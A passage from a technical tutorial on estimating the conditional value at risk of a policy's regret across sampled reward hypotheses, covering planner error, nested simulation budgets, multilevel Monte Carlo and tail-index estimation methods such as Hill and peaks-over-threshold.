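One way to check the estimate is to evaluate the apparent worst 1% of hypotheses again with fresh rollouts, which adds about 1% to the number of rollouts. In the normal example, their true losses average 2.38, which is below the true CVaR because noise kept some of the worst hypotheses out of the selected group. No 1% of the posterior can have an average true loss above the CVaR. Apart from sampling error, the true CVaR therefore lies between the new and old averages, here 2.38 and 2.98.

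### When the planner misses the best policy

A planner that doesn't find the best policy underestimates $V^*(R_i)$, and therefore regret. In the delivery example, the short route has a regret of 18 when trampling costs 20. If the planner starts from the short route and doesn't find the long one, its estimate of the best achievable return is −11. The estimated regret is then zero, and the only hypothesis under which the short route is dangerous drops out of the tail.

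Let $g_i$ be the shortfall in the best return under $R_i$. The CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the CVaRs, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z - g) + \text{CVaR}_\alpha(g).$$

A planner with a small average shortfall can therefore still cause a large error in the estimated CVaR. If the shortfall is 5 for 1% of hypotheses and zero for the rest, it averages only 0.05, but the estimated CVaR at 0.99 may be too low by as much as 5.

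The largest shortfalls probably occur under unusual hypotheses, because engineers tune a planner on typical reward functions and because starting from the previous hypothesis's policy helps less when the new hypothesis calls for very different behaviour. Training time also varies greatly between tasks. To obtain policies of varying quality, Brown and colleagues saved Atari agents after 25 to 1,450 training updates on the true game score. In the racing game Enduro, the score stayed at zero until much later, so they used agents saved after 3,125 to 4,875 updates. A planner that stopped at 1,450 updates would probably have estimated the best achievable score in Enduro as near zero, and a useless policy would have appeared to have no regret.

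Errors can also go in the other direction. A planner that tries ten equally good policies, evaluates each with an error of standard deviation 0.5 and reports the highest result will overstate the best return by 0.77 on average. Evaluating the chosen policy again with fresh rollouts removes this error but leaves the planning shortfall.

In a small environment, one can bound the shortfall by running one more round of planning. If this changes the estimated value of every state by at most δ, each estimate is within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the best achievable value, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.2. The check has to cover every state, which is impossible in an Atari game.

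Another precaution is to keep every policy the planner finds and score all of them under each hypothesis. If a policy found for another hypothesis scores higher under $R_i$ than the planner's own result, the best score in the pool is a better estimate of $V^*(R_i)$. The fixed policy also belongs in the pool, since a negative estimated regret means that it scored higher than the planner's policy. Pooling would not help in the delivery example, because no other hypothesis favours the long route.

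Brown and colleagues avoid planning error by bounding the return instead of the regret. The drawback is that a policy's return under a reward function can be low simply because every policy does badly under that function.

### Dividing a budget between hypotheses and rollouts

With a fixed number of rollouts Γ, evaluating each hypothesis more carefully leaves fewer hypotheses. Write the variance of the CVaR estimate as $A/N$ and the bias from noise as $B/n$. Since $N = \Gamma/n$, the mean squared error is

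$$\frac{A\,n}{\Gamma} + \frac{B^2}{n^2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

$$n = \left(\frac{2B^2\,\Gamma}{A}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad N = \left(\frac{A}{2B^2}\right)^{1/3}\Gamma^{2/3}.$$

This is Gordy and Juneja's allocation. As the budget grows, most of the extra computing goes to new hypotheses. The typical error shrinks like $\Gamma^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times the budget, compared with four times when the losses are exact.

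For the exponential test distribution, with 100,000 rollouts in total and a single-rollout error with standard deviation 5, the variance formula for independent draws gives A = 1.99/0.01 = 199, and the bias formula gives B = 25/2 = 12.5. The best allocation is about 54 rollouts for each of 1,852 hypotheses.

| Rollouts per hypothesis | Hypotheses | Bias from noise | Standard error | Typical total error |
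|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.25 | 0.14 | 1.26 |
| 54 | 1,852 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 316 | 316 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The table leaves out the plug-in estimator's downward bias, which is at most 0.16 here. Using twice the best number of rollouts increases the error only slightly, but using a fifth of that number triples it. The row with 10,000 hypotheses is the most misleading because it has the smallest standard error.

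The best split of the budget depends on the constants $A$ and $B$ as much as on the rates. If $A$ equalled $2B^2$, a budget of one million would mean 100 inner samples for each of 10,000 outer draws. In a finance example with the same budget, *Sample Recycling Method* (2021) uses 1,316 inner samples for each of 760 outer draws. *A machine learning approach to portfolio pricing and risk management* (2020) states that the best split for a finite budget generally cannot be worked out in advance. A pilot run can give a rough estimate of the split. Computing CVaR from half of each hypothesis's rollouts and then from all of them gives two estimates that differ by about $B/n$.

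Planning adds a fixed amount of computation for every hypothesis. Suppose that finding the best policy takes as much computation as 1,000 rollouts, and the total budget is equivalent to one million rollouts. The best number of rollouts per hypothesis is still about 116, because the added computation drops out of the derivative. But the budget is now enough for only about 900 hypotheses instead of 8,600, so the standard error rises from 0.15 to 0.47 and most of the error comes from having too few hypotheses.

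### Getting more from the same rollouts

The simplest way to reduce noise is to run the fixed policy and the planner's policy with the same random events, so that luck affecting both cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. Giles and Haji-Ali (2018), in *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation*, do something similar in a model of a financial portfolio. By their formulas, sharing random numbers and adding a related symmetry trick reduces the noise variance about elevenfold at the edge of the tail, and the bias falls by the same factor. For regret, the gain is smaller when the two policies soon reach different states.

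Gordy and Juneja remove most of the remaining bias with a jackknife, which compares estimates based on different amounts of data. It splits each hypothesis's rollouts into two halves, computes the risk measure from all the rollouts and from each half, and combines the results as

$$2\,\hat{C}_{\text{all}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat{C}_{\text{half 1}} + \hat{C}_{\text{half 2}}\right).$$

The jackknife doubles the estimate from all $n$ rollouts and subtracts the average of the estimates from the two halves. The full estimate has a bias of about $B/n$ and each half has about $2B/n$, so these biases cancel. Gordy and Juneja tested this on the probability of a large loss, whose true value was 1%. With 32 inner samples, noise raised the estimate by 0.09 percentage points, and the jackknife reduced the error to −0.003 percentage points. It also raised the standard deviation by 23%, which takes about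 50% more outer draws to offset.

Multilevel Monte Carlo, the method Giles and Haji-Ali study, instead evaluates most hypotheses crudely and a few carefully. Let $Y_n$ be the estimated excess of a hypothesis's loss over a threshold, based on $n$ rollouts. Then

$$E[Y_{64}] = E[Y_1] + E[Y_2 - Y_1] + E[Y_4 - Y_2] + \dots + E[Y_{64} - Y_{32}].$$

A separate set of hypotheses estimates each term. Estimating $E[Y_1]$ takes many hypotheses but only one rollout for each. The corrections vary less as the number of rollouts per hypothesis increases, so the corrections that use the most rollouts per hypothesis need only a few hypotheses.

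The corrections are small because each one compares estimates made from the same rollouts. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the two halves of the rollouts give losses of 7 and 9. The excess over the threshold is 3 for all the rollouts together, and the halves' excesses of 2 and 4 also average 3, so the correction is zero. The correction differs from zero only when the halves' losses fall on opposite sides of the threshold. With losses of 4 and 8, for example, the excess for all the rollouts is 1, but the halves' excesses of 0 and 3 average 1.5.

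Giles and Haji-Ali prove that the total computation needed to estimate CVaR to within an error of ε then grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ for plain nested simulation. Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times the computation instead of 1,000 times. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate is the same as with exact losses. The threshold has to be close to VaR, but a rough estimate of VaR is enough because the function whose minimum value is CVaR is nearly flat there.

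Estimating the probability of exceeding a threshold, and hence VaR, is harder because a small error in the loss can change a sample's contribution from 0 to 1. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (Xu and Wang, 2026) smooths out this jump by averaging over one of the outer variables before sampling the others, and nearly reaches the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. This requires a variable that has a known distribution, is independent of the others, and always moves the loss in the same direction, which a posterior sampled by a Markov chain rarely provides.

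When planning takes most of the computation, multilevel methods save little in estimating regret, because even a hypothesis with a single rollout needs a full search for the best policy. The levels could instead differ in planning effort, but the theory requires the error to shrink at a dependable rate as effort increases, and reinforcement learning does not meet this requirement when its return stays at zero for thousands of updates.

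### One set of rollouts for every hypothesis

Nested simulation needs much less computation when similar reward functions have similar losses, because a rollout for one also gives information about the others. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) describes results showing that, if the loss varies smoothly enough, fitting a curve across the outer draws allows almost the whole simulation budget to be spent on new outer draws, with roughly one inner sample for each.

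The rewards in Bayesian REX are linear, so one estimate of the fixed policy's expected feature totals can be used for every weight vector $w$, and no curve fitting is necessary for that policy. Brown and colleagues estimated these totals from 100 rollouts of each policy and applied the result to the whole chain of sampled weights.

With the shortcut, all hypotheses share the same error in the estimated feature totals. If that error is a vector $e$, the loss under $w$ is off by $-w^\top e$. To first order, the error in CVaR is therefore $-\bar{w}^\top e$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight vector over the worst 1 − α share of hypotheses. This error does not shrink as N grows.

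The standard error of the mean rollout score under the weights $\bar{w}$ is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of rollouts. If the standard deviation is 5, then 100 rollouts give a standard error of 0.5. For the exponential distribution, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 200,000 independent hypotheses reduces the sampling error from 0.32 to 0.03, but the combined error falls only from 0.59 to 0.50 because the rollout error stays at 0.5. Two separate Markov chains that use the same feature totals will agree closely, but both will contain all of the rollout error.

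The shortcut is still worth using, but this is a reason to run more rollouts. If the best achievable returns are already available, using all 100,000 rollouts from the earlier example to estimate one set of feature totals reduces the shared error to 0.016. With 200,000 hypotheses, the combined error is about 0.04, a tenth of the error from the best nested allocation.

Gordy and Juneja generally advise banks against reusing inner samples across the positions in a portfolio, because the pricing errors then don't cancel and reuse usually reduces computation only modestly. Their criterion favors reusing one set of rollouts across reward hypotheses, however, because this divides the amount of simulation by the number of hypotheses and, unless the errors are perfectly correlated, multiplies the variance of their average by a smaller factor.

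Rare events are a more serious problem. If a policy does something harmful in one episode out of 500, there is an 82% chance that 100 rollouts contain no example of it. The estimated total for that feature is then zero, and the computed loss is too low under every hypothesis that penalises the harm. The standard error does not reflect this, because the feature does not vary across the recorded rollouts. About 1,500 rollouts are needed for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

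## How heavy the tail is

The number of draws needed to estimate CVaR depends on how quickly large losses become rare. At α = 0.99, getting a 5% standard error takes 2,500 independent draws for the exponential test distribution, whose tail index ξ is 0, and 38,000 for the Pareto, whose ξ is 0.4. For a real posterior, ξ is unknown, and the evidence alone can't determine it because it also depends on how one chooses to scale the reward functions.

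### Three kinds of tail

Take the largest of n independent losses, subtract one constant and divide by another, choosing both constants to suit n. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the distribution of this rescaled maximum as n grows. As Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes (2026), in *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators*, state it, if the distribution settles down to anything other than a single point, the limit must be, up to location and scale,

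$$G_\xi(x) = \exp\left\{-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

or $\exp\{-e^{-x}\}$ when ξ = 0. The theorem is the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages, except that the limit has a shape, ξ, which one still has to estimate.

A limit does not always exist. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019) point out in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* that one exists for all common continuous distributions. But in the delivery example with three reward hypotheses, the largest of many regrets for the short route is almost always exactly 18, and rescaling cannot turn that single value into a smooth curve.

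The same paper gives an approximation that shows what ξ means for CVaR. For ξ below 1 and a high threshold $u$ below VaR,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \text{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{\sigma + \xi(\text{VaR}_\alpha - u)}{1 - \xi},$$

where σ is the scale of the excesses over $u$. If ξ is negative, the loss has a finite maximum, and the gap between CVaR and VaR shrinks to nothing as VaR approaches it. If ξ is zero, the gap changes little, and CVaR grows slowly with α. If ξ is positive, the gap grows with VaR, and far into the tail CVaR grows by a factor of about $10^\xi$ each time the tail probability falls tenfold.

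| CVaR at level | Bounded by 20, ξ = −0.5 | Exponential, ξ = 0 | Pareto, ξ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 18.7 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.999 | 19.6 | 7.9 | 26.4 |
| 0.9999 | 19.9 | 10.2 | 66.4 |

The bounded distribution, with $P(Z > z) = (1 - z/20)^2$, has the smallest ξ but the largest CVaR at 0.99. The tail index ξ describes how the probability of larger losses declines, and doesn't by itself determine how large the losses are.

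When ξ is positive, the average of $Z^p$ is infinite for every $p$ above 1/ξ, and *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) includes $p$ = 1/ξ itself. This is why, as noted earlier, the variance is infinite when ξ ≥ 1/2 and the CVaR is infinite when ξ ≥ 1. These infinite values are hard to detect from a sample because the plug-in estimate is always finite. For a Pareto distribution with ξ = 1, the typical CVaR estimate at α = 0.99 is roughly 500 with 2,000 draws and more than 900 with 200,000, and it does not converge as the sample grows.

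### The tail depends on the scale of the rewards

Behaviour does not determine the scale of a reward function. In Brown and Niekum's likelihood, the number $c$ multiplies every value, so doubling the rewards and halving $c$ leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

Fixing $c$ in advance only partly helps. If every demonstrated action is optimal under some reward function, multiplying that function by a growing factor $s$ makes the demonstrator look more careful, and the likelihood rises towards a positive constant. The demonstrations therefore cannot rule out large values of $s$, and the upper tail of $s$ keeps the ξ it had under the prior. If instead one action is worse than the best action by Δ under the original function, the likelihood is at most $e^{-cs\Delta}$, which makes large values of $s$ exponentially improbable.

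Brown and Niekum's normalization removes $s$. If features are between 0 and 1, it also bounds regret by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so ξ cannot be positive.

Without such a limit, the tail can be exponential or heavier. Suppose the cost C of trampling a flower bed can be any positive number, not just one of the three values in the original delivery example. The short route's regret is C − 2 whenever C exceeds 2. The demonstrations include no flower beds, so the posterior for C is the same as the prior. Each of the three priors below gives a 3% chance that C exceeds 20.

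| Prior for C | ξ | CVaR of regret at 0.99 | CVaR of regret at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 20.6 | −1 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Exponential with mean 5.7 | 0 | 30.0 | 43.1 |
| Pareto with minimum 4.9, exponent 2.5 | 0.4 | 49.7 | 127.9 |

No demonstration favours one row over another.

Normalizing the same reward functions means dividing each by the sum of its weights, which is 11 + C (10 for a delivery, 1 per unit of time and C for trampling). The regret becomes (C − 2)/(11 + C), which can approach 1 but never reach it. Under the Pareto prior, ξ changes from 0.4 to −0.4, because the distance below 1 is 13/(11 + C), which is smaller than $d$ with probability roughly proportional to $d^{2.5}$. Under the exponential prior, ξ stays at 0, even though the regret now has an upper bound.

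The best route under each hypothesis is the same as before, but a trampling penalty of 1,000 now gives a regret of 0.987 and a penalty of 100,000 gives 0.9999, so CVaR barely distinguishes them. Whether it should depends on whether the large penalty means that flower beds matter enormously or that deliveries and time matter very little. Sampling can't determine which, so an estimate of ξ has little meaning unless the normalization is reported with it.

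Clipping rewards is more drastic than rescaling whole reward functions, because it can change which policy is best. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. If engineers bound its rewards, the agent loses its incentive to take huge gains and losses into account.

### Bounded losses that look unbounded

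Cutting off the Pareto test distribution at 1,000 gives it a maximum and changes ξ from 0.4 to −1. But without the cutoff, a loss above 1,000 has a probability of about one in 32 million, so only about one in 16,000 samples of size 2,000 would contain one. In practice, any estimate of ξ would be near 0.4. That is also the useful estimate for CVaR at 0.99, because the cutoff changes the true CVaR by less than 0.01. Kwa and colleagues use "effectively heavy-tailed" for bounded distributions like this one, which reach large enough values and which a heavy-tailed model fits well over their range.

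A lower maximum has a larger effect. At γ = 0.95, normalized regret cannot exceed 20, and capping the Pareto losses at 20 reduces CVaR at 0.999 from 26.4 to 19.0.

With many reward features, samples tend to stay well below the maximum. In most of the Bayesian REX experiments, the weight vector has 64 entries and length 1. The method's preference likelihood is positive and continuous everywhere, so with a uniform prior the geometry of the sphere determines ξ for a policy's return. For $d$ weights, ξ is −2/(d − 1), or about −0.03 here, which is too close to zero to distinguish from it with any realistic sample. If the posterior covered the sphere evenly, the largest possible loss would be about 3.4 times the 0.99-VaR. Requiring the absolute weights to sum to 1 would generally give −1/(d − 1) instead, so ξ can differ between two normalizations that both bound the weights.

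### The Hill estimator

Suppose losses above a threshold $u$ follow a power law, so that

$$P(Z > z \mid Z > u) = (z/u)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Setting $s = \ln(z/u)$ turns this into

$$P(\ln(Z/u) > s \mid Z > u) = e^{-s/\xi}.$$

The logarithm of $Z/u$ therefore has an exponential distribution with mean ξ, and averaging these logarithms estimates ξ. Bruce Hill's 1975 estimator does this with the $(k+1)$-th largest loss as the threshold. Writing $Z_{(1)} \ge Z_{(2)} \ge \dots$ for the losses sorted from the largest down,

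$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{Z_{(i)}}{Z_{(k+1)}}.$$

For an exact power law it is also the maximum likelihood estimator, as *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) notes.

Suppose the ten largest of 1,000 losses are those in the table. With k = 9, the smallest of the ten is the threshold.

| Loss | 21.4 | 13.0 | 10.9 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
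| ln(loss / 6.2) | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 | threshold |

The nine logarithms add up to 3.78, so the estimate is 3.78/9 = 0.42. An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, so each logarithm has standard deviation ξ and the average of k of them has standard error

$$\frac{\xi}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The standard error of ξ here is 0.14, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.69. For a power law, the ratio of CVaR to VaR is 1/(1 − ξ), which ranges from 1.2 to 3.2 over this interval. The variance is finite only if ξ is below 1/2, and the interval includes values on both sides of that, so we can't tell from these losses whether the variance is finite. Distinguishing a ξ of 0.4 from 0.5 by two standard errors takes 64 independent tail draws, or 6,400 draws in total if the tail is the worst 1%.

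Taking logarithms makes the estimate fairly robust to a single huge loss. Doubling the largest loss to 42.8 raises the estimate from 0.42 to 0.50, while the plug-in CVaR at 0.99, the mean of the ten losses, rises from 9.8 to 11.9.

The Hill estimate is much more sensitive to the choice of zero. Adding 10 to every loss reduces it from 0.42 to 0.20, although adding a constant does not change a distribution's true ξ. Unlike regret, a negative return or a shortfall relative to a reference policy may have no natural zero, so a Hill estimate from such losses partly depends on an arbitrary offset.

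### Bias and the choice of k

Few distributions follow an exact power law all the way down to the threshold. A small k leaves few losses to average, while a large k brings in losses from outside the power-law range. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues write the estimate, for large samples, as

$$\hat\xi \approx \xi + \frac{\xi}{\sqrt{k}}\,W + \frac{A(N/k)}{1-\rho},$$

where W is a standard normal variable. The function A measures the departure from a power law, and the number ρ, which is zero or negative, says how fast that departure fades further into the tail.

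The following figures are for 2,000 draws from a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) with ξ = 0.4, which is a power law shifted to start at zero.

| k | Average Hill estimate | Standard error ξ/√k | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

With k = 200, the estimate is more than two standard errors above 1/2, which would wrongly suggest an infinite variance. Because of this bias, *Pareto models for risk management* calls the estimator "dangerous" for distributions that are only approximately Pareto.

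Analysts commonly plot the estimate against k and look for a stretch where it is stable. An alternative is to correct the bias. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues describe a correction that multiplies the Hill estimate by

$$1 - \frac{\hat\beta}{1-\hat\rho}\left(\frac{N}{k}\right)^{\hat\rho},$$

where β gives the size of the departure from a power law. In the example β is 1 and ρ is −0.4, so at k = 200 the factor is 0.72 and the estimate falls from 0.57 to 0.41. This is the best case, since it uses the true β and ρ. In practice both have to be estimated, usually from many more of the sorted losses. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues cite earlier work showing that no class of corrected estimators is best for all distributions and thresholds.

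### When ξ may be zero or negative

The Hill estimator averages logarithms that are never negative, so its estimate of ξ is never negative either. For the exponential test distribution, where ξ is 0, its estimates average about 0.32 when computed from the worst 10% of losses, 0.18 from the worst 1% and 0.13 from the worst 0.1%. An estimate of 0.18 from 20 tail draws has an apparent standard error of 0.04, which makes a light tail look convincingly like a power law. For this reason, *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) warns against using Hill plots to establish that a tail is heavy.

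Other estimators work for either sign. The moment estimator adds information from the squared logarithms. If $M_1$ is the average of the logarithms and $M_2$ the average of their squares, it is

$$\hat\xi = M_1 + 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{M_1^2}{M_2}\right)^{-1}.$$

The Pickands estimator compares gaps between sorted losses:

$$\hat\xi = \log_2 \frac{Z_{(m)} - Z_{(2m)}}{Z_{(2m)} - Z_{(4m)}}.$$

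Each halving of the tail probability raises the quantile. The increases stay equal in an exponential tail, grow by a factor of $2^\xi$ each time in a power-law tail, and shrink as a bounded tail nears its maximum. The estimator uses only three of the losses, while maximum likelihood fits a GPD to all the excesses over the threshold. Adding a constant to every loss changes neither estimate.

| Estimator | Estimate from the ten losses | Standard error if ξ = 0.4 |
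|---|---|---|
| Hill, k = 9 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Moment, k = 9 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Maximum likelihood, k = 9 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Pickands, m = 2 | 0.28 | 1.4 |

These standard errors come from large-sample formulas, so they are rough for so few losses. Even so, allowing for either sign of ξ clearly makes the estimate less precise. *Second-order refined peaks-over-threshold modelling for heavy-tailed distributions* (2009) gives the large-sample variance as $\xi^2/k$ for Hill and $(1+\xi)^2/k$ for maximum likelihood. At ξ = 0.4, maximum likelihood therefore needs about 12 times as many tail draws for the same precision. Separating 0.4 from 0.5 by two standard errors takes 784 tail draws with maximum likelihood, compared with 64 with Hill.

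It is sensible to check the sign of ξ first, using the moment estimator or maximum likelihood, and to use the Hill estimator only if ξ is clearly positive. With 20 tail draws, this check will usually be inconclusive. Assuming ξ = 0 would then be risky, because the ten losses in the example are compatible with both an exponential tail and infinite variance.

### Correlated draws

The Hill estimator still converges to ξ for many kinds of dependent data, but its standard error can be far larger than ξ/√k. Drees (2007), in *Some aspects of extreme value statistics under serial dependence*, gives a formula for a series in which each value is φ times the previous one plus an independent heavy-tailed shock. The variance is larger than for independent draws by a factor of

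$$\frac{1 + |\varphi|^{1/\xi}}{1 - |\varphi|^{1/\xi}}.$$

With φ = 0.996, which gives the autocorrelation time of about 500 used earlier, and ξ = 0.4, the factor is about 200. The worst 1,000 of 100,000 draws then provide only as much information as five independent tail draws. The naive standard error is 0.013, but the true one is about 0.18.

One remedy is to keep only the largest loss from each cluster, as engineers do when they record the highest wave in each storm. Drees considers this most appropriate when clusters are short and clearly separate, and wasteful when they are long. Another remedy is to fit a time-series model and apply the Hill estimator to its residuals, but Drees warns that even modest departures from the model can ruin the results. This method is also a poor fit for samplers like PolicyWalk because they repeat the same reward function after every rejected proposal.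 Comparing estimates of ξ from several independent chains requires no time-series model, although all the chains may miss the same region.

### What researchers have measured

Published measurements for reward models cover the tail of a single reward model's scores over a language model's outputs, which is different from the tail discussed here.

Kwa and colleagues proved that a penalty for moving away from the starting policy may not protect against errors in the reward if those errors are heavy-tailed. They then examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences and the larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model both looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. The larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, with a Hill estimate of about 0.20.

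That value is close to the 0.18 that an exponential distribution gives over its worst 1%, so it is weak evidence of a power law. Kwa and colleagues judge it consistent with a light tail. The value also depends on the reward model's zero, which is arbitrary. These models were small by 2026 standards, and Kwa and colleagues caution that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026, *Best-of-Tails*) found that the heaviness of the score tail varies widely from prompt to prompt. Their method generates many responses and uses a Hill estimate of the tail to decide how far to trust the highest scores. In one experiment, they computed the estimate for 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each. They used the top √N scores for each prompt, here 32, which gives a standard error of about 18% of the estimate. They warn that estimates can be noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

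Hsu and colleagues' numbers need converting before they can be compared with Kwa and colleagues'. Hsu and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and apply the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − r), where r is the scaled reward. Their index κ therefore corresponds to ξ = −κ, and a "heavy" tail in their sense means that many responses score close to the maximum. Every reward distribution they measure is bounded by construction. κ also depends on the assumed maximum, because dividing by a larger one brings the ratios between the gaps 1 − r closer to 1 and so lowers κ.

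Neither paper measures how one policy's loss varies across reward hypotheses, and the tail over outputs is a poor guide to that variation. In the delivery example, each hypothesis allows only two returns, so the tail over outcomes is bounded. But with a Pareto prior on the trampling penalty, the short route's regret across hypotheses follows a power law.

The missing measurement would take little computation for Bayesian REX, because calculating a policy's return under each sampled weight vector takes 64 multiplications. Researchers could estimate ξ for the shortfall relative to a reference policy, at several thresholds and in several independent chains. The geometry already gives a ξ of about −0.03 at the very end of the tail, but ξ over the worst 1% or 0.1% of hypotheses matters more for CVaR, and it depends on the preferences and the policy.

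## Extrapolating past the sampled losses

At α = 0.999 and N = 2,000, the plug-in estimator averages only the two largest losses. At α = 0.9999 it returns the largest one, which averages 31 for the Pareto test distribution, less than half the true CVaR of 66. The peaks-over-threshold method fits a curve to a larger group of high losses, such as the worst 10%, and extends it to levels where the sample has few losses or none.

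### Fitting a curve to the excesses

The method has four steps.

1. Choose a threshold $u$ below the VaR of interest.
2. Subtract $u$ from every loss above it. The differences are the excesses.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood.
4. Calculate VaR and CVaR from the fitted curve.

The GPD has two parameters, the tail index ξ and a scale σ. It approximates the probability of an excess larger than $y$ by

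$$P(Z - u > y \mid Z > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

or by $e^{-y/\sigma}$ when ξ = 0. When ξ is negative, the curve ends at $y = -\sigma/\xi$.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, justifies using this family. Suppose the rescaled maxima of the loss settle down to a limit with tail index ξ. Then every threshold $u$ has a scale σ(u) such that

$$\lim_{u \to z_{\max}} \sup_{y} \left| P(Z - u \le y \mid Z > u) - G_{\xi,\sigma(u)}(y) \right| = 0,$$

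where $G$ is the distribution function of the GPD and $z_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, which may be infinite. In words, the largest gap between the true curve and the GPD shrinks to nothing as the threshold rises. The theorem doesn't say how high the threshold must be for the gap to be small.

A loss exceeds VaR with probability 1 − α, and it must exceed $u$ to do so. Writing $s = P(Z > u)/(1-\alpha)$ and solving for VaR gives

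$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(s^\xi - 1\right).$$

Averaging this over all levels from α to 1 gives, for ξ below 1,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{s^\xi - 1}{\xi}\right].$$

In practice, the share of sampled losses above $u$ replaces $P(Z > u)$.

In the Pareto test case with N = 2,000, let $u$ be the 90th percentile, which is 2.51. About 200 losses exceed it, and their excesses follow a GPD with ξ = 0.4 and σ = 1.0. At α = 0.99, $s$ is 0.10/0.01 = 10 and $s^\xi$ is 2.51, so the formula gives

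$$2.51 + \frac{1.0}{0.6}\left[1 + \frac{1.51}{0.4}\right] = 10.5,$$

which is the true CVaR. But a real fit has to estimate ξ, and with 200 excesses the standard error is $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.1. Moving ξ down or up by two standard errors while keeping σ fixed changes the CVaR to about 7.4 or 17.5. This exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because samples that give a high ξ tend to give a low σ. Adjusting σ accordingly narrows the range to between 8.2 and 15.3.

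Troop and colleagues (2021) derive a large-sample variance for the extrapolated CVaR. Applying it to both test distributions, with the same sample size and threshold percentile, gives the following standard errors.

| | True CVaR | Plug-in standard error | GPD standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, α = 0.99 | 5.61 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Exponential, α = 0.999 | 7.91 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Pareto, α = 0.99 | 10.52 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
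| Pareto, α = 0.999 | 26.41 | 18 | 9 |

Extrapolation hardly helps at α = 0.99, where the sample already has 20 losses in the tail. In the Pareto case at α = 0.999, it halves the standard error, as quadrupling the number of draws would. Both distributions follow a GPD exactly above the threshold, so these results are a best case for extrapolation.

A fit with a positive ξ gives some probability to arbitrarily large losses, including impossible ones, so if the maximum possible loss is known, one should cap the fitted curve there.

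### Choosing the threshold

Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as choosing k for the Hill estimator, because a low threshold increases bias and a high one leaves fewer excesses. The Burr distribution, $P(Z > z) = (1 + z^c)^{-d}$, can be a difficult case. With c = 0.375 and d = 4, it has a tail index of 0.67 but approaches a power law very slowly. The figures below are approximate because they come from the first-order formulas in Troop and colleagues' paper.

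| Threshold | Draws | Excesses | Bias in ξ | Standard error of ξ | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96th percentile | 50,000 | 2,000 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 99.6th percentile | 50,000 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 96th percentile | 2,000 | 80 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 99.6th percentile | 2,000 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

With 50,000 draws, the higher threshold is better. With 2,000 it doubles the error, so one has to accept a large bias.

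One can check a threshold by raising it. If the excesses over $u$ follow a GPD, the excesses over any higher threshold $u'$ follow one too, with the same ξ and a scale of $\sigma + \xi(u' - u)$. In the Pareto case, going from the 90th to the 95th percentile raises σ from 1.0 to 1.3 and leaves ξ at 0.4. Estimates of ξ that drift steadily as the threshold rises suggest that the first threshold was too low.

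*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) includes a test of this kind in a protocol for GPD fits to language-model evaluation scores. The protocol also tests goodness of fit and the size of the effect, and researchers commit to it before seeing the results. This prevents them from trying thresholds until one gives the answer they expected. However, with 20 or 30 excesses, a goodness-of-fit test has little power to reject a bad fit, so passing it is weak evidence of a good fit.

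### How well extrapolation works in simulations

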